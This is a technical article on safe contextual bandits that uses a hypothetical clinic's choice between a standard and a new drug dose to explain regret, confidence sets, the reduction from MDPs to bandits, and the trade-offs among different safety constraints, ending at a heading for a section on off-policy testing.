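# Safe reinforcement learning with contextual bandits: constraints, sample efficiency and robustness to distribution shift

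## The contextual bandit and when a decision problem fits it

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the learner, improves its decisions by making them and observing the results. A contextual bandit is a reinforcement learning problem with one decision per case. The learner sees some information about the case, picks an action, and observes the outcome of that action only, before a new case arrives. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the examples of a website choosing which advertisement to show on a page and a doctor in a clinical trial choosing between a new drug and a placebo for each patient.

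The name "bandit" comes from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. In the multi-armed bandit problem, which the statistician Herbert Robbins introduced in 1952, a gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts and can learn about a machine only by playing it. The contextual version adds information about the current case. *Action Centered Contextual Bandits* (2017) places it midway between the plain bandit, which has no such information, and full reinforcement learning, in which each decision also affects later situations.

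### The protocol and a running example

In each round $t$, the learner observes a context $x_t$, which is everything it can see about the case before acting, and chooses an action $a_t$. It then observes a reward, which it should maximize, and a cost, which it should keep under a limit $\tau$. It does not observe the reward or cost of the actions it did not choose. *Eluder-Dimension-Free Regret for Stage-Wise Constrained Contextual Bandits via Offline Regression* (Hu, Simchi-Levi and Azizan, 2025) uses this setup. A policy is a rule that assigns to each context either an action or a probability for each action. The protocol also covers fine-tuning a language model, where the prompt is the context and the whole answer is the action.

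A hypothetical clinic sees a stream of patients, each of them once, and gives each patient either the standard dose of a drug or a new dose. The context is the patient's record. The reward is 1 if the patient recovers and 0 if not; the cost is 1 if the patient has an adverse event and 0 if not. The standard dose has a recovery rate of 0.50 and an adverse-event rate of 0.04. Nobody knows either rate for the new dose. The clinic's limit on the adverse-event rate is $\tau = 0.10$.

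The standard dose is a safe action because the clinic knows in advance that it meets the cost limit in every context. Its safety gap, the limit minus its expected cost $c_0$, is $\tau - c_0 = 0.06$. The clinic's baseline policy, which it uses before learning starts, is to give everyone the standard dose.

When a patient recovers on the new dose, the clinic does not find out whether the standard dose would have worked too. A learner that never tries the new dose learns nothing about it, so it has to explore, choosing some actions partly to learn their effects. This need for exploration distinguishes a bandit from ordinary prediction, where the program is shown the right answer whatever it predicted.

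### Regret

The usual measure of a learner's performance is regret, the total expected reward that it loses compared with the best policy that meets the same constraint. Write $r(x,a)$ for the expected reward of action $a$ in context $x$, and $\pi^*$ for that best policy. Over $T$ rounds,

$$\mathrm{Reg}(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[r\big(x_t,\pi^*(x_t)\big)-r(x_t,a_t)\Big].$$

Suppose the new dose cures 60 percent of patients and stays under the adverse-event limit. Each patient given the standard dose adds 0.10 to the regret, so a clinic that gives it to 1,000 patients can expect 100 fewer recoveries than with the new dose. If the new dose exceeds the limit and the clinic prohibits such doses, the standard dose is the best permitted choice. A clinic that gives it to everyone then has zero regret, even if the new dose would have cured more patients.

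### Confidence sets, optimism and pessimism

To carry what it learns from one patient to another, the learner needs a model. The simplest is linear. Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits*, describe each pair of context and action by a list of $d$ numbers, the feature vector $\phi(x,a)$, and assume that the expected reward is $\phi(x,a)^\top\theta^*$ for some unknown parameter vector $\theta^*$. The learner fits $\theta^*$ by regularized least squares: with $\phi_s$ the features and $r_s$ the observed reward in round $s$,

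$$V_t=\lambda I+\sum_{s<t}\phi_s\phi_s^\top,\qquad \hat\theta_t=V_t^{-1}\sum_{s<t}\phi_s r_s .$$

The matrix $V_t$ records how much data the learner has in each direction of the feature space, and the small constant $\lambda>0$ keeps the estimate stable when there is little data.

A single best estimate is not enough to act on safely. The learner also needs a confidence set, meaning all the models still compatible with the data at a stated probability of error $\delta$. The standard construction is due to Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), in *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes*. It is an ellipsoid around the estimate:

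$$\mathcal{C}_t=\big\{\theta:\ \|\theta-\hat\theta_t\|_{V_t}\le\rho_t\big\},\qquad \rho_t=R\sqrt{2\log\frac{\det(V_t)^{1/2}\det(\lambda I)^{-1/2}}{\delta}}+\sqrt{\lambda}\,S .$$

Here $\|z\|_V=\sqrt{z^\top V z}$, $R$ bounds the size of the noise and $S$ bounds the length of $\theta^*$. The ellipsoid is narrow in directions with many observations and wide in directions with few. With probability at least $1-\delta$, it contains $\theta^*$ in all rounds simultaneously. This guarantee is important because the learner analyzes its data after each patient and uses the results to make the next choice, which invalidates ordinary confidence intervals.

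The clinic already knows the rates for the standard dose, so if it treats all patients as alike, the only unknown for each outcome is the new dose's rate. With $\lambda=1$, $S=1$, $\delta=0.05$ and $R=1/2$, the value for outcomes between 0 and 1, the formula gives an interval of 0.26 on either side of the estimate after 100 patients on the new dose. If the fitted recovery rate is 0.55 and the fitted adverse-event rate is 0.06, the intervals still include a recovery rate of 0.81 and an adverse-event rate of 0.32.

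What should the learner do with so wide a range? For the reward, the classic answer is optimism: act on the best value that the confidence set allows. The upper-confidence-bound rule (UCB) puts this into a formula,

$$a_t=\arg\max_{a}\Big[\phi(x_t,a)^\top\hat\theta_t+\rho_t\,\|\phi(x_t,a)\|_{V_t^{-1}}\Big],$$

the estimate plus a bonus for uncertainty. The new dose scores 0.81 against 0.50 for the standard dose, so the learner tries it. If the new dose is worse, its score sinks as the outcomes come in, and once it falls below 0.50 the learner drops it.

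Optimism about cost would be unsafe, so the learner is pessimistic and assumes the highest cost that the confidence set allows. That cost is 0.32, well above the limit of 0.10, so a pessimistic rule forbids giving the new dose outright to the same patient on whom an optimistic rule would try it. *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett, 2024) builds its algorithms by combining optimism about reward with pessimism about cost.

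Pessimism requires a lot of data. To bring the worst case down from 0.32 to 0.10 with the estimate still at 0.06, the clinic would need about 5,300 patients on the new dose. A textbook 95 percent interval reaches the same width with about 135. The ellipsoid needs more patients partly because it allows for the largest noise a yes-or-no outcome can have, although a rare event varies much less. It also has to stay valid however often the learner checks the data. Intervals designed for rare events would narrow this gap, but a clinic that checks its data after every patient cannot simply use the textbook interval.

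### What a regret of order d√T means

With the optimistic rule, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues prove that regret grows no faster than $d\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors. As long as the confidence set contains the true parameter, the optimistic score of the chosen action is at least as high as the true value of the best action. The regret of the round is therefore at most the difference between the chosen action's score and its true value, which is at most twice the uncertainty bonus. A bonus is large only when the action's features point in a direction with little data, and taking the action adds data in that direction, so the squares of $\|\phi_t\|_{V_t^{-1}}$, each capped at 1, add up to at most order $d\log T$ over all rounds. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum without the squares is at most order $\sqrt{dT\log T}$, and the radius $\rho_t$ contributes another factor of about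 $\sqrt{d\log T}$.

Total regret of this order keeps growing, but the average per patient, $d/\sqrt{T}$, goes to zero. Quadrupling the number of patients doubles the total and halves the average. If the number of features $d$ doubles, the learner needs four times as many patients to reach the same average. Ignoring constants and logarithms, an average regret of 0.05 takes 1,600 patients with 2 features and 40,000 with 10. These are worst-case figures. The same paper shows that regret grows only with powers of $\log T$ if the best action beats every other by a fixed margin.

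All of this depends on realizability, the assumption that the true reward and cost functions belong to the class of models that the learner fits. Suppose the new dose has an adverse-event rate of 0.04 in 90% of patients and 0.24 in the 10% with weak kidneys, for an average of 0.06. A model with no term for kidney function converges on 0.06 for everybody. The confidence set shrinks around that figure until the learner treats the new dose as proven safe even for patients with weak kidneys, whose adverse-event rate is more than twice the permitted rate. More data make this worse, because they remove the uncertainty that was limiting the learner's use of the new dose.

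### Why the three aims conflict

Safety, sample efficiency (learning from few cases) and robustness to distribution shift conflict with each other. The clinic can learn about the new dose only by giving it to patients. If the true adverse-event rate were 0.20, the first hundred of them would have about 20 adverse events, compared with 4 on the standard dose. As Kazerouni and colleagues point out, a learner explores most at the start, when it has the least data. The clinic could lower the risk by giving the new dose to one patient in ten, but it would then need 1,000 patients to collect the same hundred outcomes, and if the new dose is better, most of the 1,000 would get the worse treatment. The estimates may also become wrong under distribution shift, when the conditions in which the learner acts differ from those in which it collected its data. This could happen if a neighbouring hospital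 closes and older patients begin to arrive. A cautious learner that has settled on one dose gathers no new data on the other, so it may never notice that its estimates are wrong.

### When a sequence of decisions reduces to a bandit

The standard model of full reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has states, actions, and a probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$ of moving to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. The learner aims to maximize the sum of rewards over time, often with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A contextual bandit is the special case in which the transition probabilities don't depend on the action. The learner's actions then don't affect future states, so the best action is the one with the highest immediate reward.

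The most important question is whether actions affect later contexts, which can be tested by assigning actions at random and comparing the contexts that follow. *A Bayesian Approach to Learning Bandit Structure in Markov Decision Processes* (Zhang, Gottesman and Doshi-Velez, 2022) states the null hypothesis as $P(s'\mid s,a)=P(s'\mid s)$ and advises testing only features that an action could plausibly affect. A phone message, for example, might change the user's engagement but not the weather. The clinic fits a contextual bandit as long as it sees each patient only once. It no longer fits when patients return to have their dose adjusted, because their tolerance of the drug and their willingness to return depend on their previous treatment.

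Contexts can depend on one another and still meet this condition, although *Reinforcement Learning* defines the bandit more strictly, with each context independent of the one before. A flu season may make this week's patients resemble last week's, but it does not change which dose is best for any of them. The confidence ellipsoid of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also remains valid for features that arrive in any sequence. Independence matters when the average over past cases is used to predict the average over future ones.

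Outcomes also have to arrive in time. *An Actor-Critic Contextual Bandit Algorithm for Personalized Mobile Health Interventions* (2017) defines the problem so that the reward is revealed before the next decision point. *To update or not to update?* (2020) observes that rewards mostly come late in practice, although most bandit algorithms assume that they come immediately. Slow updating by itself does little harm, since Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues show that a learner can revise its choice only about $\log T$ times and still have almost the same regret bound. Outcomes that arrive at different speeds are more dangerous. If recoveries show within a week and adverse events take a month, the learner sees the benefits of the new dose before its harms. When only half of the adverse events have been recorded, a true rate of 0.12 looks like 0.06 and passes a limit of 0.10. The remedy is to count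 a patient only when that patient's outcome is complete, although this slows learning.

In a contextual bandit problem, one case must not affect another. An antibiotic breaks this rule if heavy use breeds resistance and lowers the recovery rate of later patients. So does any treatment that takes up a bed or a nurse that somebody else needs. A constraint alone can also link cases. Pacchiano and colleagues describe "knapsack" bandits, in which every action draws on one shared budget, so the actions allowed in a round depend on how much of the budget earlier actions used.

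Finally, a problem fits the bandit model only if no action can lead to a state that cannot be left. Regret analysis assumes that a mistake affects only the round in which it is made. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2023) gives an example where this assumption fails. In one state the cost limit is 0.1 and every available action has a cost of 0.5, so no choice there is safe and the error was to enter the state. The paper's method relies on an emergency stop, an action that returns the system to its starting state from anywhere. No such action can bring back a patient who dies, but the clinic's problem can still be a bandit if the cost records the full harm, because the death does not change the condition in which the next patient arrives. It is easier to overlook that the programme itself can end. Kazerouni and colleagues imagine a manager who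 shuts the learner down when its losses pass a threshold, and a clinical trial likewise has no further rounds once an ethics board has closed it.

### What the reduction gains and what it hides

Treating a problem as a bandit rather than an MDP reduces the number of quantities to learn. One of the simulations by Zhang and colleagues, modelled on an app that sends walking suggestions, has 24 states and 2 actions. If the learner keeps a separate estimate for each state and action, it has to estimate 48 average rewards when the problem is treated as a bandit. Treating it as an MDP adds 1,104 free transition probabilities.

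Some designers choose a bandit even when they know that actions have delayed effects, which a bandit ignores. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions*, expected messages from a tooth-brushing app to affect how users responded later. They still used a bandit because the data were very noisy and there would be only 140 decisions per user. They argued that a learner that tried to model transitions from so little data would get noisy or inaccurate estimates of the delayed effects and might learn hardly anything during the study. They describe a bandit as an MDP method with the discount factor set to zero, an extreme form of regularization that adds some bias but reduces variance.

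Ignoring the future accepts bias in exchange for lower variance. This trade is good only while data are limited, because variance shrinks as data accumulate and bias does not. Ignoring future effects can be the right choice for 140 decisions but may be the wrong one for 14,000. Zhang and colleagues point out that in most MDPs a bandit algorithm never finds the best policy, even with infinite data.

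### Reminder messages: a bandit that misjudges

A clinic can send each patient a weekly reminder to record their symptoms, and the reward is 1 if the patient responds that week. Messages help now and annoy later. The response rates are these:

| | No message this week | Message this week |
|---|---|---|
| No message last week | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Message last week | 0.15 | 0.25 |

A message raises this week's response rate by 0.10 and lowers next week's by 0.15, so each one does net harm. A patient who never gets a message responds at a rate of 0.30, or 15.6 times in 52 weeks on average. A patient who gets one every week responds at a rate of 0.40 in the first week and 0.25 after that, or 13.15 times in 52 weeks on average.

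A contextual bandit wrongly learns to send the message every week, because the response is 0.10 higher with a message in both rows of the table. It makes this error whether or not the context includes last week's message. If that feature is left out and messages are assigned by coin toss, the average response is 0.325 with a message and 0.225 without, which is also a difference of 0.10. More data would not correct the error, because it would only make the estimate of this difference more precise.

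Regret does not reveal the problem either, because it compares the chosen action with the best action in the contexts that actually occurred, and in those contexts the message was always the better choice for that week. The learner therefore has zero regret even though its patients respond less than they would have if it had done nothing. A per-round safety constraint can fail in the same way. If messages made patients more likely to leave the programme a week later, every round could meet a limit on departures caused that week while the programme gradually lost its patients.

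Randomizing the messages and comparing the following week's responses would expose the problem. With the usual 5 percent error rate and 80 percent power, detecting a difference of 0.15 takes about 140 patients in each group. Detecting a difference of 0.03 takes about 3,900, so a weak delayed effect is easy to miss. The loss from missing it is limited, however. When a learner takes the best immediate reward, its average loss per decision cannot exceed the largest difference in future value between two actions. Here that difference is 0.15, and the immediate gain offsets 0.10 of it, so the actual loss is 0.05 a week.

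### Options between a bandit and a full MDP

The cheapest repair is to keep the bandit and subtract an estimate of the delayed harm from the reward. In an MDP, sending a message is right when

$$r(s,1)-r(s,0)\;>\;\gamma\Big(\mathbb{E}[V^*(s')\mid s,0]-\mathbb{E}[V^*(s')\mid s,1]\Big),$$

where action 1 is to send, action 0 is not to, and $V^*$ is the value of the future under the best policy. A plain bandit sets the right-hand side to zero. In the reminder example it equals $0.15\gamma$, so messages are worth sending only if $\gamma$ is below two thirds. A penalty of 0.15 per message brings the bandit to the correct decision, and so does any penalty above 0.10. The weakness is equally plain. If the true delayed loss were only 0.05, the same penalty would stop messages that help, and nothing in the immediate rewards would reveal the mistake.

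Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, designed a penalty of this kind for the tooth-brushing app and described it as a crude proxy for the right-hand side above. The penalty applies only when the app sends a message to a user who has recently received many. One part starts when messages went out at roughly half of the past week's decision times and the user was already brushing well. The other starts at roughly 80 percent for any user. Experts set these thresholds, and the team tuned the sizes of the two parts in simulation. The learner therefore has no extra parameters to estimate while the app is in use, but how well the penalty works depends on how accurate the simulator is.

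A further step is to estimate the delayed effect as data come in. *Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) does this for HeartSteps, an app that suggests short walks. It compresses a user's history of messages into one number, the "dosage", which shrinks by 5 percent at each decision time and rises by 1 after any message. A small MDP, in which actions affect the future only through the dosage, yields a threshold $\eta$. The app becomes likely to send a suggestion when the estimated immediate benefit probably exceeds $\eta$, and setting $\eta$ to zero reduces the method to the bandit. In simulations built from the records of 37 people, the method collected more total reward than a standard bandit for 29 of them. Some of that advantage may come from the method's protection against errors in its model of activity without messages, which the standard bandit lacked. In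 the field pilot, the threshold reacted too slowly. One participant's response began to fade about six days before the app started to send fewer suggestions.

A designer who cannot tell which model applies can use the method of Zhang and colleagues, which combines a bandit algorithm with an MDP algorithm. The method continually updates the probability that actions do not affect later states, and at the start of each episode it chooses the bandit algorithm with that probability and the MDP algorithm otherwise. In simulations, it beat the bandit algorithm in true MDPs and the MDP algorithm in true bandits. But in the walking simulation, when actions had a moderate effect on later states, it needed a lot of data to rule out the bandit model and had higher regret than the MDP algorithm alone. The method also assumes that the environment does not change over time.

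When delayed effects are large, or when harm builds up over a course of treatment, the problem calls for a constrained Markov decision process, which is an MDP with a cost function beside the reward. In the form that Wachi and colleagues call conventional, the learner maximizes expected total reward subject to

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H}\gamma^{h}g(s_h,a_h)\Big]\le\xi,$$

where $g$ is the cost of each step, $H$ the number of steps and $\xi$ the limit on their sum. If the clinic's patients returned every month for a new dose, the state would include the doses so far and the sum would run over the whole treatment. Much of the bandit machinery survives the move. Pacchiano and colleagues cite later work that carries optimism about reward and pessimism about cost over to constrained MDPs, including versions with a limit on every step. The safe action becomes harder to supply. For a patient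 on a first visit the standard dose will do, but after months of treatment the clinic would have to know a dose that is safe given everything the patient has already taken.

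## Choosing what the safety constraint requires

The clinic could apply a 0.10 limit on the adverse-event rate to the year's total, to the average patient or to each patient separately. A policy that meets the limit under one reading can fail badly under another.

### Limits on a running total

A baseline constraint compares the learner with the policy already in use. Kazerouni and colleagues require that at every round $t$

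$$\sum_{i=1}^{t} r(x_i,a_i)\ \ge\ (1-\alpha)\sum_{i=1}^{t} r(x_i,b_i),$$

where $b_i$ is the baseline policy's action and $\alpha$ is the fraction of the baseline's reward that the operator is willing to lose. With $\alpha=0.10$, the clinic must expect at least 450 recoveries among its first 1,000 patients, compared with 500 on the standard dose. If the new dose cured only 30 percent, the learner could give it to at most a quarter of them. This form suits a company that has a working strategy and mainly fears losing revenue while the learner explores. It suits the clinic less well, because adverse events do not appear in the formula. A dose that cured 60 percent of patients and injured half of them would pass.

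A total budget limits the sum of costs instead. Sarkar and Sinha (2026), in *A Simple Reduction Scheme for Constrained Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Contexts*, write it as

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(x_t)}\big[c(x_t,a)\big]\le B_T .$$

This suits interchangeable resources, such as an advertiser's money or a nurse's hours. Adverse events are different because they happen to particular people. With a budget of 100 events per 1,000 patients, the clinic could give 130 patients a dose that injures half of them, give the other 870 the standard dose, and still expect just under 100 events.

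In Sarkar and Sinha's main setting, a budgeted learner's regret is measured against a policy that must meet the cost limit at every round, but the learner only has to keep its total violation small. Low regret therefore does not show that the learner was safe at each round.

### Expected cost at every round

A stage-wise constraint requires

$$c(x_t,\pi_t)\le\tau\quad\text{for every } t,$$

where $c(x,\pi)$ is the expected cost when policy $\pi$ chooses in context $x$. As Pacchiano and colleagues point out, this constraint does not depend on history, so a month without adverse events earns no credit for the next. One of their examples is an app whose notifications raise engagement but may drive customers to opt out. The form suits decisions in which every case is a different person. A policy that meets it also meets a total budget of $T\tau$, but the reverse does not hold.

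An expected cost is an average, and the designer has to decide what it averages over. Suppose that the new dose has an adverse-event rate of 0.02 in 90 percent of patients and 0.50 in the 10 percent with liver disease. The average is

$$0.9\times0.02+0.1\times0.50=0.068,$$

which passes a limit of 0.10. If the limit applies to the average over contexts, the clinic may give the new dose to everyone. It would then expect 68 events per 1,000 patients, 50 of them among the 100 patients with liver disease.

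Hu and colleagues rule this out by requiring the limit to hold in every context. The clinic could then give the new dose to the 90 percent of patients without liver disease and the standard dose to the rest, for an average event rate of 0.022. Limiting the average over contexts is reasonable when the whole population shares the burden, as with a laboratory's workload. Even the stricter limit can't account for liver disease that is missing from the record, just as a model with no term for kidney function can't account for weak kidneys.

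The designer must also decide whether to constrain the randomized policy or the action it draws. Suppose a policy gives patients with liver disease the new dose with probability 0.13 and the standard dose otherwise. Its expected cost in that context is $0.13\times0.50+0.87\times0.04$, just under 0.10, so it meets the limit in every context. Yet 13 of every 100 such patients get the new dose, which injures half of them. Hu and colleagues accept this and state that an individual action may exceed the limit. Pacchiano and colleagues study both versions and note that constraining the action often makes the learner overly conservative.

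A practical advantage of constraining only the policy is that the learner can explore from the first round by randomizing between an unproven action and a safe one. Even if the new dose injured everyone who received it, the clinic could give it with probability 0.06 and stay within the limit. But the dose has already been chosen by the time treatment starts, and a clinic would struggle to defend giving a patient a dose with a risk of 0.50 on the grounds that it was chosen at random.

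### Realized cost and its tail

Expected cost also averages over chance variation in the outcome. Suppose the clinic measured toxicity with a blood marker, scaled so that 0.10 is the highest acceptable reading. Two doses each produce an average reading of 0.08, so both satisfy a limit of 0.10 on expected cost. Readings are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.01 for the first dose and 0.05 for the second. About 2 percent of patients would exceed 0.10 on the first dose, compared with about 34 percent on the second.

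Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026), in *Safety by Design*, constrain the realized cost $C_t$ instead:

$$\mathbb{P}(C_t\le\tau)\ge1-\delta .$$

In their model a larger dose $a$ raises both the average toxicity and its spread, through a known dose-response curve $g(a)$ that runs from 0 to 1. A sufficient condition for the constraint is

$$g(a)\Big(c(x)+\kappa\sqrt{2\log(1/\delta)}\Big)\le\tau,$$

where $c(x)$ is the patient's expected toxicity at full dose and $\kappa$ bounds the size of the noise. For $\delta=0.05$ the safety margin at full dose is $2.45\kappa$. If the clinic knew that the noise was normal, $1.64\kappa$ would do. The dose with a standard deviation of 0.01 fails the condition narrowly, at 0.104, although only 2 percent of its readings exceed the limit.

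This method doesn't need to be given a safe action in advance, because a dose of zero has zero cost in the model. This assumption holds for side effects but not for an illness that gets worse without treatment. The guarantee also applies to each round separately, so with $\delta=0.05$ the clinic could see about 50 excessive readings among 1,000 patients.

The constraint on realized cost is a limit on value at risk, the level that costs exceed with probability at most $\delta$. It ignores how far they exceed it. Suppose two doses each push 5 percent of patients over the limit, one to a reading of 0.11 and the other to 0.90. Both meet the constraint. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) separates them, because it is the average cost in the worst fraction $1-\beta$ of outcomes. Mandi, Berden and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning*, use the standard formula

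$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta(C)=\min_{\eta}\Big\{\eta+\frac{1}{1-\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C-\eta,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

At $\beta=0.95$, $\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta$ is 0.11 for the milder dose and 0.90 for the other. *Risk-Constrained Thompson Sampling for CVaR Bandits* (2020) uses it as a constraint, choosing the action with the lowest average loss among those with $\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta\le\tau$. When no action qualifies, *Constrained regret minimization for multi-criterion multi-armed bandits* (2020) chooses the one with the smallest CVaR, which amounts to relaxing the limit $\tau$ just enough for one action to qualify.

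The two tail measures are useful when harm comes in degrees, but they add nothing when the cost is either 0 or 1, because both then only limit the probability $p$ of an adverse event. A realized cost under 0.10 means that no event occurred, so the constraint on realized cost becomes $p\le\delta$. CVaR becomes $p/(1-\beta)$, capped at 1, so a limit of 0.10 at $\beta=0.90$ is the same as $p\le0.01$.

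Limiting tail risk also requires choosing between protecting the average patient and protecting every patient. Mandi and colleagues distinguish the CVaR within each context from the CVaR of all outcomes pooled, and prove that the pooled CVaR is at least as large as the average of the CVaRs within contexts. In the liver example with $\beta=0.90$, the pooled CVaR is 0.68. The values within contexts are 0.20 for most patients and 1 for those with liver disease, an average of 0.28. A limit on the pooled CVaR therefore also limits the average, but the CVaR in a particular context can still exceed that limit.

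Researchers still pool over contexts because a learner usually sees only one outcome per context. Mandi and colleagues note that a learner cannot estimate the spread of outcomes in a context from one outcome without a model of that spread. Wan, Li and Wu (2026) also pool over contexts in *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits*. They show that the error in a policy learned from logged data shrinks at the same $1/\sqrt n$ rate for CVaR as for the mean. However, the constant is much larger for CVaR. For outcomes between 0 and 1 and $\beta=0.95$, an error of 0.01 in the estimated distribution can change the CVaR by as much as 0.20.

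### Harm compared with the status quo

The constraints on cost count patients who do badly, whether or not they would have done better on the old treatment. *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Jin and Egami, 2026) describes an intervention that benefits 60 percent of a group and harms the other 40 percent by the same amount. A rule that maximizes the average outcome treats the whole group, including the 40 percent who are harmed.

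To limit such harm, write $Y(1)$ for a patient's outcome on the new treatment and $Y(0)$ for the outcome on the status quo, where 1 is good and 0 is bad. Jin and Egami require

$$\mathbb{P}\big(Y(\pi(X))<Y(0)\big)\le h,$$

so that at most a fraction $h$ of patients do worse under the policy than they would have done if nothing had changed. This suits cases in which people have a special claim not to lose what they already had. The limit is an average over the population, though. Treating a random tenth of patients meets $h=0.10$ even if the treatment harms every one of them.

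For rare adverse events, this constraint adds little to a limit on expected cost. The new dose can only cause an event in a patient who has one on that dose, so if at most 10 percent of patients have events, the dose causes events in at most 10 percent. With a common outcome such as recovery, many more patients could be worse off than the averages suggest.

### What data can establish about individual harm

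No patient receives both treatments at once, so nobody observes $Y(0)$ and $Y(1)$ together. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, therefore object to basing treatment on individual harm, and doubt that the unobserved outcome meaningfully exists. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, proves that the fraction harmed by a change of policy can be identified from data only if, in almost every context, the two policies agree or the outcome of one treatment is certain.

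Kallus's reply is to bound the quantity. If $\mu_0(x)$ and $\mu_1(x)$ are the recovery rates on the old and new treatments, the fraction harmed by moving everyone to the new one lies between

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max\{\mu_0(X)-\mu_1(X),0\}\big]\quad\text{and}\quad\mathbb{E}\big[\min\{\mu_0(X),1-\mu_1(X)\}\big],$$

and no tighter bounds follow from the data. Suppose the new dose cures 60 percent of the clinic's patients, against 50 percent on the standard dose. If all patients look alike, the fraction harmed is anywhere from 0 to 0.40. The new dose may cure everyone whom the standard dose would have cured and another 10 percent besides. Or it may fail 40 percent who would have recovered and cure 50 percent who would not. A larger trial cannot tell these apart.

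Better records can narrow the range. Suppose they can be used to divide patients into two equal groups, and the recovery rate rises from 0.90 to 0.95 in one group and from 0.10 to 0.25 in the other. The overall averages are the same as before, but the upper bound falls from 0.40 to 0.075.

A designer can then put the limit on worst-case harm. *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions* (Scauda, Freidling and Zhao, 2026) maximizes the average outcome while keeping expected harm under a limit for every joint distribution that fits the data. For yes-or-no outcomes, the best policy ranks groups by average gain divided by worst-case harm. In the paper's example, one group's success rate can rise from 0.15 to 0.65, a gain of 0.50 with a worst-case harm of 0.15. Another group's can rise from 0.55 to 0.95, a gain of 0.40 with a worst-case harm of 0.05. The second group ranks higher despite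 its smaller gain, because its ratio is 8 and the first group's is 3.3.

Jin and Egami's method limits harm with a guarantee that holds for finite samples. A patient receives treatment only after a statistical test rejects the hypothesis that the treatment would harm that patient. With data from a randomized experiment, the limit holds even if the outcome model is wrong, provided new patients come from the same population.

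Protecting against the worst case can greatly reduce the number of recoveries. With $h=0.10$ and patients who all look alike, the clinic could give the new dose to only a quarter of them, because $0.25\times0.40=0.10$. It would gain 25 recoveries per 1,000 patients instead of 100, possibly to prevent harm that does not exist. With the better records, the worst case is below the limit, so everyone can have the new dose.

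This loss is Dawid and Senn's ethical objection. In their example, treatment raises the recovery rate from 0.21 to 0.49, and the proportion harmed could be anywhere from 0 to 0.21. Treating everyone produces the most recoveries, so any rule that withholds treatment to avoid harm produces fewer. *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) likewise argues that a policy chosen to avoid counterfactual harm will in general let more people die. However, Sarvet and Stensrud (2024) show in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* that both approaches lead to equivalent decisions in uncontroversial settings. Where they differ, the harm limit rests on the view that making someone worse off is worse than failing to help someone else, and more data will not settle whether that view is right.

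### Counterfactually safe reinforcement learning

Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, carry individual harm over to repeated decisions. For an action $a$ and a reference action $a'$, they define the harm rate in context $x$ as

$$\mathrm{HR}(x;a,a')=\mathbb{P}\big(Y(a)<Y(a')\mid X=x\big).$$

The learner then maximizes the outcome minus a penalty proportional to this rate. In an example with four patients and two steps, surgery at both steps gives a total outcome of 30 and harms half of the patients on average. Surgery at only the first step gives a total of 29 and harms a quarter.

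To get a single number instead of a range, Li and colleagues assume how the two outcomes vary together. With jointly normal outcomes, average outcomes $r$, standard deviations $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_{a'}$, and correlation $\rho$, the harm rate is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{r(x,a')-r(x,a)}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_{a'}^2-2\rho\,\sigma_a\sigma_{a'}}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. Data can supply everything here except $\rho$. If the new action is better by one standard deviation on average and both actions have equal spread, the harm rate is 24 percent at $\rho=0$, 16 percent at $\rho=0.5$ and about 1 percent at $\rho=0.9$. Li and colleagues recommend trying a range of values. Their theorems bound the learned policy's excess harm, but they assume that the estimated harm rate converges to the true one, which it will not do if $\rho$ is wrong.

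They tested the method on HIV treatment using 60 months of records for 8,916 synthetic patients. A policy trained on outcomes alone had an estimated outcome score of 6.06 and a harm rate of 0.268. Across three penalties and three correlations, the harm-aware policies cut the harm rate by 51 to 76 percent and lowered the outcome score by 6 to 19 percent. Both kinds of policy had much higher outcome scores and lower harm rates than the treatment pattern in the data, which had an outcome score of 3.35 and a harm rate of 0.383.

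These harm rates come from the formula, since nobody observed the harm. The reported rate for the outcome-only policy is 0.268 at all three correlations, although the formula makes it depend on the correlation. The experiment therefore shows that the penalty lowers modelled harm while making outcomes moderately worse, but it shows little about how much the harm estimates depend on $\rho$.

### Matching the constraint to the problem

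The table sets out what a designer must know before using each constraint and which failures can still occur when the constraint holds.

| Constraint | What must be known beforehand | Failure it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative reward at least $(1-\alpha)$ times the baseline's | The baseline's expected reward, or a way to estimate it | Any number of adverse events, if reward stays high |
| Total budget | The budget and the number of rounds | Many injuries in a short period or a small group |
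| Expected cost under $\tau$, averaged over contexts | How common each context is | A badly exposed minority, such as the patients with liver disease |
| Expected cost under $\tau$ in every context | A safe action and a model class that contains the true cost function | Harm to groups that the context does not distinguish; extreme outcomes; dangerous draws, if only the policy is constrained |
| Realized cost under $\tau$ with probability $1-\delta$ | A bound on the noise and, in Dragazis and Pacchiano's method, the dose-response curve | Outcomes of any severity in a fraction $\delta$ of cases |
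| CVaR under $\tau$ | A bound on the largest possible cost, or a model of the tail | With pooled outcomes, a severe tail in some contexts |
| Individual harm under $h$ | The status quo, and either data good enough for useful bounds or an assumed correlation | Harm concentrated in one group; benefits lost to excess caution |

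## Testing a new policy on logged data before deployment

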